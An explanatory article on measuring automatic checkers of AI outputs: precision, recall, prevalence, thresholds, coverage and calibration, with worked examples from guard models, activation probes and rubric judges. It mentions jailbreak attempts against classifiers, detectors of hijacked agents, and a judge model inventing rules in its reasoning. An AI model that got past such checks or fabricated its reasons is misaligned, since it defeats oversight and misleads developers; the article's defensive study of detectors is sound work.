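# Precision and recall in automatic detectors of violations by generative models

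## What do precision and recall mean for a checker of AI outputs?

Companies that run generative models (models that produce text, images or actions) often place automatic checkers between the model and its users. A checker reads each output and flags those that look harmful or seem to break a written policy. Every checker makes mistakes, which are measured by precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are violations. Recall is the share of all violations that the checker flags. A checker can do well on one and badly on the other.

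In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could still claim the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the website ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and could not get the difference back. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told him and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

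The ruling mentions no automatic checker, but a typical one would have passed the reply, which was wrong only about the airline's own rules. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a mistaken refund offer lies far outside the fixed harm categories of models such as LlamaGuard, a classifier from Meta that screens text for risks like violence and self-harm.

Developers use checkers to block bad outputs before a user reads them. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 such systems, calls them the primary safeguard against misuse in deployed applications. Evaluators use checkers to count violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to label a daily sample of posts, so that the company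 can estimate how often users view content that breaks its policies. Those who train models also need verdicts, to reward good answers and penalise bad ones. The same written rules can serve both training and counting. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes guides that the company uses both to teach ChatGPT how to answer people in distress and to track how well it does.

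In a developer's product, a false alarm withholds a harmless answer, and a miss lets a bad one reach the user. In training, a false alarm penalises a good answer, and a miss rewards a bad one. When an evaluator counts violations, false alarms raise the count and misses lower it, so the total can be about right even if many individual verdicts are wrong.

### The four outcomes of a check

A violation is an output or action of a generative model that is harmful or breaks a stated rule. The written rules form the specification, which may be a usage policy, a document on how the model should behave (a "model spec") or a grading rubric. What counts as a violation can change when the specification does. Dobi and colleagues label each post under the policy in effect that day, so the same post can be acceptable one week and a violation the next.

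A detector is any automatic checker that flags possible violations. It may be code that searches for a forbidden phrase, a trained classifier, or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted with the rules and asked for a verdict. Evaluators measure how often a detector is right by comparing its verdicts with trusted labels, usually from people who know the rules well.

Take an invented case. A model produces 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are violations. The detector flags 80% of the violations and, by mistake, 0.5% of the acceptable outputs. Each check then has one of four outcomes:

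| | Violation | Acceptable output |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 800 true positives (TP) | 495 false positives (FP) |
| Detector passes it | 200 false negatives (FN) | 98,505 true negatives (TN) |

The usual metrics are ratios of these counts:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 800 / 1,295, or 62%.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 800 / 1,000, or 80%.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 495 / 99,000, or 0.5%.
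- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.70.

The names vary by field. Recall is also called sensitivity, true-positive rate or detection rate. Some evaluators replace the false-positive rate with its complement, specificity. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, describes specificity as the share of safe content that a checker allows.

F1 combines precision and recall into one score because either is easy to maximise alone. A detector can get perfect precision by flagging a single blatant violation and nothing else, or perfect recall by flagging everything. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower one when they are far apart. Garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, the documentation of a tool that probes language models for failures, uses F1 as the main score for ranking detectors. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight,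 which suits few real uses because a missed violation and a false alarm are rarely equally serious.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is the most familiar metric but the least useful one here. Google warns in its teaching material on classifiers that when only 1% of cases are positive, a model that never flags anything is 99% accurate. The detector in the table gets 99,305 verdicts right, so its accuracy is 99.3%, barely higher than with no detector.

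### Why precision depends on prevalence

A drop in prevalence, the share of all outputs that are violations, lowers precision even if the detector doesn't change. Suppose the model improves and only 100 of its next 100,000 outputs are violations. The same detector flags 80 of the 100, along with 0.5% of the 99,900 acceptable outputs, or about 500. Precision drops to 80 out of 580, or 14%, so about six of every seven flags are false.

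The other summary scores are no better. F1 falls from 0.70 to 0.24, which moves the detector from "good" to "poor" on garak's grading scale. Accuracy rises slightly, to 99.5%, but a detector that never flags anything would now reach 99.9%.

In general, with prevalence π, recall r and false-positive rate f:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The term πr is the share of all outputs that the detector flags rightly, and (1 − π)f is the share that it flags wrongly. When violations are rare, 1 − π is close to one, so the false flags stay almost constant while the true ones dwindle. The whole denominator is the flag rate, the share of outputs that the detector flags for any reason. In the example it falls from 1.3% to 0.58%. An evaluator who took flags for violations would report that the problem had shrunk by a little over half, when in truth it had shrunk by nine tenths. (Good estimates of r and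 f allow a correction.)

Rearranging the formula shows that for at least half of a detector's flags to be correct, r/f must be at least (1 − π)/π. That minimum is 99 at a prevalence of 1% and 999 at 0.1%. The example's detector has a ratio of 160, which is enough at 1% prevalence but far too low at 0.1%. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, stresses that this kind of limit applies to every classifier, including human judgment.

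Prevalences this low are common. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% showed signs of suicidal thinking. Those figures describe what users write, and bad replies to such messages must be rarer. At a prevalence of 0.01%, the example's detector would have a precision below 2%. Prevalence also depends on whether messages or users are counted, since the 0.01% of messages corresponded to 0.07% of the users active in a week.

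A detector's precision in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its precision in another. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) tested one detector of economic announcements on three sets of candidate dates, of which 100%, 82% and about 10% were real announcements. The detector's precision was 100%, 91% and 18%, respectively. The 100% precision carries no information about the detector, because no flag can be wrong when every candidate is real.

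Test sets for AI checkers come close to that situation. The set that Waibl and colleagues built for output filters holds 1,000 harmful exchanges and 300 harmless ones, and the detector in the example would show a precision of 99.8% on it. Waibl and colleagues report the detection rate and the false-positive rate, which is sensible because neither depends on prevalence. But 300 harmless exchanges are too few to measure a small false-positive rate accurately. A detector with a true rate of 0.5% would raise one or two false flags among them, and a detector with a rate of 0.1% would most likely raise none. At a prevalence of 0.1% and a recall of 80%, the first detector would have a precision of 14% and the second a precision of 44%.

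One remedy is to compute precision for a stated prevalence instead of the test set's prevalence, as in *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of monitors for language models. The models' own error rates need the same caution. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* notes that the company's new mental health tests are deliberately hard and that error rates on them do not represent average traffic.

Recall need not change with prevalence, because it is calculated only from violations. It can still change if violations are harder to catch in one place than in another. Huang and colleagues' counts imply a recall of 90% on their first set of dates and about two thirds on the other two sets.

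The false-positive rate also depends on what the acceptable outputs look like. A filter for sexual content may rarely misfire on general chat but often misfire on a medical website, where people discuss anatomy. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measures this effect for software agents that attackers have taken over. With attacks at 2% of cases, one detector had a precision of 11.7% when all the other cases were ordinary, and 3.9% when all of them were hard to classify. So a precision figure needs to come with the prevalence and a description of the acceptable cases.

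### What a threshold does

Many detectors compute a score for each output and flag the output when its score exceeds a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold can only remove flags, whether true or false. Recall can therefore only fall or stay the same, as Google points out, and the same holds for the false-positive rate. Precision usually rises, because violations should be more common among the highest scores, but it can fall if, for example, news reports that quote threats score higher than the threats themselves.

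The table below continues the invented case of 100,000 outputs with 1,000 violations. The middle row is the detector from before.

| | Recall | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 90% | 2% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| Middle threshold | 80% | 0.5% | 800 | 495 | 62% |
| High threshold | 50% | 0.05% | 500 | about 50 | 91% |
| A better detector | 90% | 0.3% | 900 | 297 | 75% |

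Moving from the middle threshold to the high one removes about 445 false flags and adds 300 missed violations. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. At the high threshold, the checker has a precision of 91% but misses half of all violations. Precision doesn't reflect these misses because its formula doesn't include false negatives.

The last row is a different detector, whose scores separate violations from acceptable outputs more cleanly. It has higher recall and fewer false flags than the middle row, and changing the old detector's threshold could not improve both at once. For this reason, Waibl and colleagues look for the Pareto frontier, the set of detectors for which no other detector is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Their measures include speed and price.

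Researchers often summarise a detector's behaviour at all thresholds in one number, the AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable output, so random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. It does not depend on prevalence. The detector of hijacked agents with the precision figures above had an AUROC of 0.88, but in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one, at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks and with the study's own mix of ordinary and hard cases.

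### Coverage is a different quantity from recall

Air Canada's chatbot made a kind of error that a fixed-category checker has no category for. Such gaps lower a detector's coverage, which is the share of the kinds of violation that occur that it has a rule, label or training example for. Recall is the share of individual violations that the detector catches, whatever their kind.

Coverage and recall can differ widely. Suppose that the 1,000 violations in the example fall into ten kinds and that the detector has rules for four common ones, which account for 850 violations. It flags 800 of those 850 and none of the other 150, so its coverage is 40% and its recall is 80%. If the evaluators build their test set from the same four kinds, they will measure a recall of 94%. If usage then shifts so that the four kinds make up only 300 of every 1,000 violations, true recall falls to 28% while the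 test result stays at 94%.

Real checkers differ in which kinds of violations they are designed to detect. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares filters that clean training text with guard models such as LlamaGuard. Among sentences that no filter had flagged, 69% of LlamaGuard's "unsafe" verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, which none of the filters were designed to detect. Some of those verdicts may be false alarms.

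Adding a rule to a checker increases its coverage but may not raise its recall much. When Hoover and colleagues gave a later version of LlamaGuard custom rules as an extra category, it reached an F1 of only 13% on their test of business policies. Recall also varies between risk categories. On one social-media test set in *Poly-Guard* (2025), a version of LlamaGuard caught 54% of violations on average, but 75% in its best category and 24% in its worst.

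Recall can also exceed coverage, because a trained classifier or an LLM judge may flag a kind of violation that nobody listed if it resembles one that somebody did. Code that matches strings can't do this. For example, one garak detector searches replies for a marker that a well-known trick causes models to print when they abandon their rules. The detector misses any reply that breaks the rules without printing the marker, and changing the threshold doesn't help because the string is either present or absent. To catch such a reply, someone has to notice it and write another matching rule.

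## How are automatic violation detectors built?

Every detector needs some description of what counts as a violation, and detectors differ mainly in how developers supply it. Developers can write the description into code, train a classifier on labelled examples, or give a language model the description along with each output it checks. For a language model, the description can be a policy or a rubric, which is a list of specific questions, each answered with a score or with yes or no.

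| Design | What the developer supplies | What the detector returns |
|---|---|---|
| Code check | Patterns or reference answers | A flag, sometimes with the correct answer |
| Trained classifier | Thousands of labelled examples | A score |
| Policy-reading model | A written policy, sent along with each output | A verdict, often with reasons |
| Rubric judge | Questions about each case | Answers that code adds up to a score |

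### Code checks

The simplest code check searches an output for listed strings, as garak's marker detector does. It needs no training, takes almost no compute and always returns the same result for the same text.

Such checks miss violations worded any other way, and they also raise false alarms. In 1996, people in the English town of Scunthorpe could not sign up for the internet provider AOL because its profanity filter found a four-letter profanity in the town's name. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) retells the case as a warning to safety teams choosing a detector.

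For images, the usual equivalent is perceptual hashing. A program reduces each image to a short fingerprint that barely changes when someone resizes the image, and compares it with the fingerprints of known illegal images. This finds copies, but an image generator mostly produces new pictures, so hashing alone would miss most of its violations. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), an announcement from a non-profit that builds open safety tools, describes pairing hashing with a trained classifier from OpenAI that detects new child sexual abuse images.

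Code can also check an output against known answers. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, built such a checker for the factual claims that language models make about chemicals. It works in three steps:

1. Search patterns pull out pairs of names and values, such as a drug and its molecular formula. The code matches whole words only, so that "benzene" does not match inside "nitrobenzene".
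2. The checker tries the cheapest test first. Checks of whether a formula is well formed settled 41% of the checkable claims, lookups of names in databases such as PubChem settled 49%, and tables of measured or calculated properties settled the remaining 10%.
3. A formula must match the database exactly. For a number v with reference value v_ref, the checker raises a flag if |v − v_ref| is larger than a set tolerance. For formation energies, which describe how stable a compound is, the tolerance is 0.15 electronvolts per atom or 25%.

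The first step limits the whole design, because the code can't check a claim it fails to extract. Polat and colleagues' patterns found a usable formula in 80% of the relevant answers, but a usable space group (a crystal's symmetry class) in only 54%. Formatting alone can cause the checker to miss errors. About half of the formulas from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models they tested, were wrong, but the checker caught almost none of them because the model wrote its formulas with special subscript characters that the patterns could not read.

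### Classifiers trained on labelled examples

To build a conventional classifier, people first label thousands of texts as safe or unsafe under a fixed policy. Training then adjusts the classifier until its scores separate the two groups. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, such a classifier never receives the policy. It infers the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common, and it must be retrained when the policy changes. But it is fast and inexpensive to run.

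Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, generates the examples from written rules instead. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe detectors that are meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They built them as follows:

1. The team wrote a "constitution", which lists harmful and harmless categories of content. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry.
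2. A language model without training in refusal wrote requests across all the categories, then both harmful and harmless replies to them. Another language model removed refusals that had slipped in.
3. The team multiplied these examples by translating, paraphrasing and reformatting them while keeping their meaning. It also added machine-written jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and a pool of ordinary harmless material.
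4. The team fine-tuned language models on the result, which means that it continued the training of finished models until they gave good harmfulness scores.

The list of harmless content matters as much as the list of harmful content. A classifier trained only on weapons questions and small talk could learn to flag all chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found the harmless list essential for limiting false alarms and expanded it substantially in their second version.

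Generating training data from a constitution makes updates fast, since the team can edit the constitution and generate new data. But the label of a synthetic example depends on the model that wrote the example. If that model misapplies a category, the classifier will learn the same error, and a test set generated by the same model won't reveal it.

Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier for requests and another for replies. The reply classifier has to give its verdict while the model is still writing, so it produces a score after every token (a word or part of a word). The training label y, however, covers the whole reply: 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. For a reply of T tokens, training minimises this loss:

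L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1, …, T

Here p_t is the predicted probability, after t tokens, that the full reply is harmful. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as p_t moves away from the label. L_NTP is the usual loss for predicting the next token, which the team kept as a regulariser with weight λ.

There are two natural ways to define p_t. It can be the score at token t alone, or the highest score so far. The second matches real use better, because once the classifier has stopped a reply it can't take the decision back. But it makes training unstable, since only the highest-scoring token then affects the update. The team therefore blended them:

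p_t = (1 − ω) · σ(z_t) + ω · max(σ(z_1), …, σ(z_t))

The raw score, or logit, at token t is z_t, and the sigmoid function σ turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. The weight ω starts at 0 and rises to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

In automated tests with chemical-weapons questions, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. Some attempts used disguises that were absent from the training data, but all were based on the same ten questions, on a subject that the constitution covers at length. The result shows that a trained classifier can recognise a new form of a violation that the constitution lists, but the tests did not cover kinds of violation that it leaves out.

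In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a classifier with fixed harm categories, on the test of custom business rules that Hoover and colleagues built for DynaGuard. It flagged 6 of the 267 violations and nothing else, which gave it a precision of 100% and a recall of 2.25%. Although its input included the rules, the classifier still sorted everything into the categories from its training.

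### Reading request and reply together

A classifier that reads only the reply misses violations that depend on the request. "Yes, you can double it" may be good advice about a recipe but dangerous about a medicine. Anthropic's successor system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), therefore replaced the pair of classifiers with a single "exchange classifier". It first assesses the request alone. Then, as the model writes, it assesses each new batch of tokens together with everything before it.

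The exchange classifier took no special training, because the existing request classifier worked well when the team gave it the reply too. It used about 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers. In tests by paid attackers, the older system had 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000. The rate fell by half, but at the old rate 226,000 queries would have produced only about four failures, so chance could explain much of the difference. A better argument for the design is that the exchange classifier can use the request when it judges the reply, which the reply classifier could not.

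### Probes on a model's internal activations

Cunningham and colleagues also built a much cheaper detector, which needs no second language model. When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p_t = σ(Wᵀψ_t + b)

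The vector ψ_t holds the activations at token t, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. The best version used the activations of all layers at once. Versions that used fewer layers missed more jailbreaks.

A probe like this is jumpy, and a single odd token can push its score over the threshold. The team therefore averaged the raw scores over the last M tokens during training, with M = 16:

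z̄_t = (1/M) · Σ (Wᵀψ_{t−k} + b), summed over k = 0, …, M − 1

If fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores +8, the average is (8 − 30)/16, or about −1.4, which gives a 20% probability of harm. The +8 token alone would give a probability above 99.9%. A passage that is harmful throughout still has a high average. In use, the team replaced the window with an exponential moving average, which gives older tokens steadily less weight and requires storing only one number.

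The second change concerns the labels, which again describe whole exchanges. Imagine two exchanges that open with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared opening, because half of the copies carry the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by weighting each token's penalty:

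w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ), summed over all scored positions s

With τ = 1, the value used in the paper, a token with a smoothed score of +4 gets about 3,000 times the weight of a token with −4. The loss therefore barely increases when the probe scores the opening of an exchange as harmless, even if the exchange later becomes harmful, but it increases sharply when the probe confidently flags a harmless exchange. This weighting suits a detector that stops a reply at its first alarm.

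The team trained the probe on about a quarter of the available exchanges, using labels from a larger classifier. More data did not help. On roughly 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe did nearly as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The team calculated that, for an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

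The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, perhaps because the probe uses activations and the classifier uses text. Averaging their raw scores gave better results than either alone. The production system calls the classifier only when the probe's score is high, then weights the probe's score by 0.55 and the classifier's by 0.45. A probe only works with the model whose activations it was trained on, so customers who reach a model through a company's interface usually can't build one.

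### Models that read the policy

The classifiers described so far have their rules built in. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 for anyone to download, instead takes a written policy as input, along with the text to judge under it. It writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict. A gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating without collecting labelled examples, and could change the rule by editing the policy.

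The model is a public version of Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Answers earned a reward for matching human experts' verdicts on policy questions, so the model learned how to apply policies in general. Safety Reasoner also checks images and videos from OpenAI's generators step by step and can block them in real time. The public version reads only text and comes in two sizes, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters.

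OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy. It also reports F1 on two public test sets, OpenAI's own moderation set from 2022 and ToxicChat, a collection of user requests to a chatbot:

| Model | All policies right | F1, moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
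| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before the extra training) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The scores in the first column are better than they look, because a model must be right under every policy at once. With ten policies and independent errors, for example, a model that is right 93% of the time under each policy would get all ten right less than half the time. The last row shows that the extra training added almost 14 points when the model had to handle several policies, but only about 2.5 points on the two public sets, whose subjects are familiar to any large model. The training seems to have improved the model's reading of policies more than its recognition of toxic text.

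OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labeled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends them for complex risks where performance matters most. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers fine-tuned from the small Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped more jailbreaks and raised fewer false alarms than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it was only prompted to classify. OpenAI also warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy, so it may mislead a developer who reads it to understand a verdict.

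Detectors also have trouble with long policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of rising difficulty. The models had to name every rule that the conversation broke. Under the easiest policies, with about 16 independent rules, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b named exactly the right set in 38.6% of cases. When the policies also contained exceptions and conditions, its score fell to 2.0%. GPT-5.5, a much larger general model, scored 54.0% and 35.3% respectively.

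Exact matching is strict, because a model that finds five of six broken rules still fails. Language models wrote the test and its answer key, and human experts who checked a sample agreed with the key a little over 90% of the time. Neither point explains the fall from 38.6% to 2.0%, since both also apply to the easy policies.

The model seems to have more trouble combining the rules than understanding any one of them. When Zhang and colleagues presented one rule at a time, together with the parts of the policy that bear on it, the same model's score on the harder policies rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. This method requires many more calls to the model, and someone has to work out beforehand which exceptions belong to which rule.

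The typical mistakes they found were subtler forms of the Scunthorpe problem. When rules were simple, models often reacted to a keyword and ignored its context, for instance by blaming a chatbot for a statement that it had only quoted or had denied. When rules had exceptions, models tended to focus on a phrase that resembled the exception's condition and overlook evidence that the exception did not apply.

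### Later versions and rivals

OpenAI's later additions to gpt-oss-safeguard include ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, introduced in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026). Competing models from other groups include DynaGuard, which judges conversations under custom rules, and AdaGuard (September 2026), which extends the idea to agents, which are models that use tools and take actions.

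Feng and colleagues trained AdaGuard on 10,939 examples, many of them in contrasting pairs. In some pairs they kept the agent's actions fixed and changed the policy, so that an email allowed under one policy was forbidden under the other. A model can't classify both examples in such a pair correctly by learning that certain actions are generally bad. In other pairs they kept the policy fixed and changed the actions.

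They then applied reinforcement learning with a graded reward. Naming exactly the broken rules earns 1, and an unreadable answer earns −1. An incorrect set of rules earns

−0.5 + F_set + 0.25 · F_seq

where F_set measures the overlap between the named and the broken rules in the same way as F1, and F_seq also takes their order into account. If an agent broke two rules, naming one of them earns 0.33 and naming both plus a wrong one earns 0.5, before a small deduction for long answers. Naming only a wrong rule earns −0.5, the same as reporting no violation.

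The table shows precision and recall for the simpler question of whether there was any violation at all:

| Model | Precision and recall on DynaGuard's test | Precision and recall on AdaGuard's test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (fixed categories) | 100%, 2% | 76%, 26% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 88%, 69% | 62%, 73% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 77%, 75% | 96%, 82% |
| GPT-5.2 (general model) | 89%, 75% | 69%, 94% |

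Each specialised model does best on the test its own makers built. A detector that reads the policy when it gives its verdict evidently still depends on its training data. About half of the cases in both tests are violations. If only 1% were, DynaGuard's precision would drop from 88% to roughly 7%.

Some detectors are also designed for speed. *LPG* (2026), a paper on faster policy-reading detectors, found that detectors that write out their reasoning run more than ten times slower, which makes them too slow for live moderation. PolicyLM, which the company Musubi added to ROOST's collection of open models in October 2026, reads the policy and returns only a score between 0 and 1 for each category, in a single pass. Ponak and colleagues say this makes it fast enough for live chat, but it doesn't give the explanation that a reasoning model would.

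### LLM judges with a rubric

A policy describes violations in general. A rubric breaks the judgment of a particular case into small questions, which makes it useful when a violation is a matter of degree. Sharma and colleagues needed to know whether a reply that got past their classifiers contained real help towards a weapon or only vague remarks. Their procedure had four steps:

1. A model without safeguards answered each forbidden question, to show what a fully helpful reply would contain.
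2. A language model turned the recurring key facts in those answers into a rubric for that question.
3. A judge compared the reply under test with the rubric and gave a point for each match. One sample reply, written in French, got 6 points out of 12.
4. The team counted the reply as a violation if it reached at least half the average score of the unrestricted answers.

The judge can recognise paraphrased and translated content, which a string match cannot. But it awards points for matching facts, which favours long replies, and some rambling answers scored well because of their length. The judge also had difficulty separating general knowledge from instructions that someone could act on, which can produce both false alarms and misses. Later tests added a step that decodes disguised text, a check for refusals and a final judge that checks whether the reply answers the original question. A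 dangerous detail that is missing from the rubric still earns no points.

Rubrics can also be checklists of yes/no questions, which Zhang and colleagues used to create SafePyramid's answer key. Three language models answered the questions for every rule and cited evidence from the conversation, and a majority vote decided each label. Answers to narrow questions with cited evidence are easier for a person to audit than one overall verdict. However, three models with similar training may make the same mistake, which a majority vote would not correct.

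### Are code checks more precise than language models?

Polat and colleagues ran a hand-written checker and an LLM judge on the same chemistry claims, so their study is a good test of whether hand-written checks are more precise than language models but catch fewer violations. They also tried two detectors that sample the model's answer to the same question eight times. One flags a claim when the answers disagree. The other, called semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning and measures how scattered they are.

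| Detector | Molecular formula: precision, recall | Formation energy: precision, recall | Space group: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code check | 0.51, 0.92 | 0.55, 0.31 | 0.20, 0.69 |
| LLM judge | 0.86, 0.71 | 0.53, 0.53 | 0.67, 0.38 |
| Disagreement | 0.40, 0.85 | 0.36, 0.67 | 0.17, 0.17 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.31, 0.93 | 0.51, 0.57 | 0.27, 0.20 |

On formulas and space groups, the code check had higher recall than the judge but much lower precision, the opposite of the assumption. The code check was slightly more precise only on formation energies, where its recall was far lower. About 22% of the formulas in the study's baseline were wrong. If the same share applies to this comparison, the code check flagged about a quarter of the correct formulas and the judge about 3%.

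Code compares two values exactly, but a detector can still be wrong if it extracts the wrong value or checks the claim against the wrong reference. The clearest example involves the band gap, a property that determines how a material conducts electricity. The checker's database held calculated band gaps, which tend to be lower than measured ones, while the language models gave measured values. Of 116 flags, 107 were for correct answers, so the precision was at most 8%. Once Polat and colleagues accepted either kind of value, the error rate fell from 34.6% to zero.

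Parsing caused similar trouble in grading answers about physical constants. The first grading program dropped the exponents from numbers in scientific notation, which accounted for about 23 of the 29 apparent errors. Only reading the flagged answers one by one revealed the fault.

The code check has one advantage that precision and recall leave out, which is that it comes with the correct value. Polat and colleagues fed that value back to the model and asked it to revise its answer. If e₀ is the error rate before correction, the rate afterwards is

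e₁ = e₀(1 − r_d · r_p) + (1 − e₀) · φ · ρ

where r_d is the detector's recall during this process, r_p is the share of caught errors that the model then repairs, φ is the false-positive rate and ρ is the chance that a false alarm leads the model to spoil a correct answer. For formulas, e₀ was 22%, r_d was 0.82 and r_p was 0.97. Ignoring the last term, the equation predicts an error rate of 4.5%, and the team observed 4%. The check's many false alarms did little damage here, since the model usually kept a right answer when shown a matching reference.

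A flag without a reference value helped much less. For formation energies, adding the disagreement detector raised recall from 19% to about 95%, but the final answers did not improve. The new flags signaled only that something might be wrong, and the model often produced another wrong number when it tried again.

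## Where is the flagging threshold set, and when does precision come first?

Whoever runs a detector that returns a score has to choose its threshold, and the right choice depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a miss. A tool that comments on programmers' code can miss some bugs and still be useful, but misses are far less acceptable in a filter against weapons instructions.

### A cost rule for flags

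OpenAI runs an automatic reviewer that reads proposed changes to software and comments on likely bugs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain how the company built it and give a formula for what a comment is worth. Let P be the probability that a finding is correct, S the cost that a correct finding saves, V the cost of checking it and F the cost of a false alarm. The expected value of showing the finding is then

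P · S − V − (1 − P) · F

V has no probability attached because someone has to check every finding, right or wrong. Showing a finding pays off when the expression is above zero, which means that P(S + F) must exceed V + F. The formula therefore implies a threshold:

flag when P > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose that checking a finding takes 10 minutes, a false alarm wastes another 20, and a correct finding saves 100 minutes of later repairs. The threshold is 30/120, or 0.25, so the reviewer should report any finding that is more than 25% likely to be correct, even if it is probably wrong. If a correct finding saves only 40 minutes, the threshold rises to 30/60, or 0.5. If it saves 10 minutes or less, the threshold is at least 1, and the finding isn't worth reporting even if it is certainly correct. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

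The rule has no separate term for a missed bug, but every miss forfeits S. For example, the reviewer might have ten candidate findings, whose probabilities of being real bugs are 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.45, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. On average, 4.8 of them are real.

| Findings shown | Precision | Recall | Value if S = 100 | Value if S = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top four (threshold 0.5) | 81% | 68% | 270 | 75 |
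| Top seven (threshold 0.25) | 63% | 92% | 318 | 54 |
| All ten | 48% | 100% | 276 | −12 |

When bugs are serious, a threshold that is too strict is about as bad as no threshold. Showing every finding is worse than having no reviewer if the bugs are minor. Precision also ends up well above the threshold, because the threshold is only the minimum certainty a finding needs to be worth showing.

Recall in this table covers only bugs that the reviewer considered. Bugs that the reviewer didn't list have no probability, so changing the threshold can't recover them.

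### Checking that scores are probabilities

The rule works only if P is a calibrated probability. A detector is calibrated if about 30% of the outputs it scores at 0.3 are violations, and likewise for every other score. Many detectors rank outputs well without being calibrated. A detector can have an excellent AUROC even if only half of the outputs it scores at 0.9 are violations.

To check calibration, evaluators collect scored findings, have people label them, and group them by score. Suppose 200 findings have scores between 0.2 and 0.3. If about 50 are correct, the scores in that range are well calibrated. If only 20 are correct, a finding with a score of 0.25 has about a 10% chance of being correct, and a threshold of 0.25 lets through many findings that do more harm than good. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct findings in each group against the group's average score, and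 a calibrated detector's points lie near the diagonal.

A common summary is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |c_b − s_b|, summed over all groups b

Here n_b is the number of outputs in group b, N is the total number of outputs, c_b is the share of the group that are violations and s_b is the group's average score. Suppose 300 outputs have an average score of 0.25 and 10% are violations, while another 100 have an average score of 0.85 and 80% are violations. The error is then 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.05, or 0.125. For setting a threshold, the gap between scores and the share of violations near that threshold matters more than the average gap. If the scores are consistently too high or too low, engineers can fit a curve that converts them into observed frequencies.

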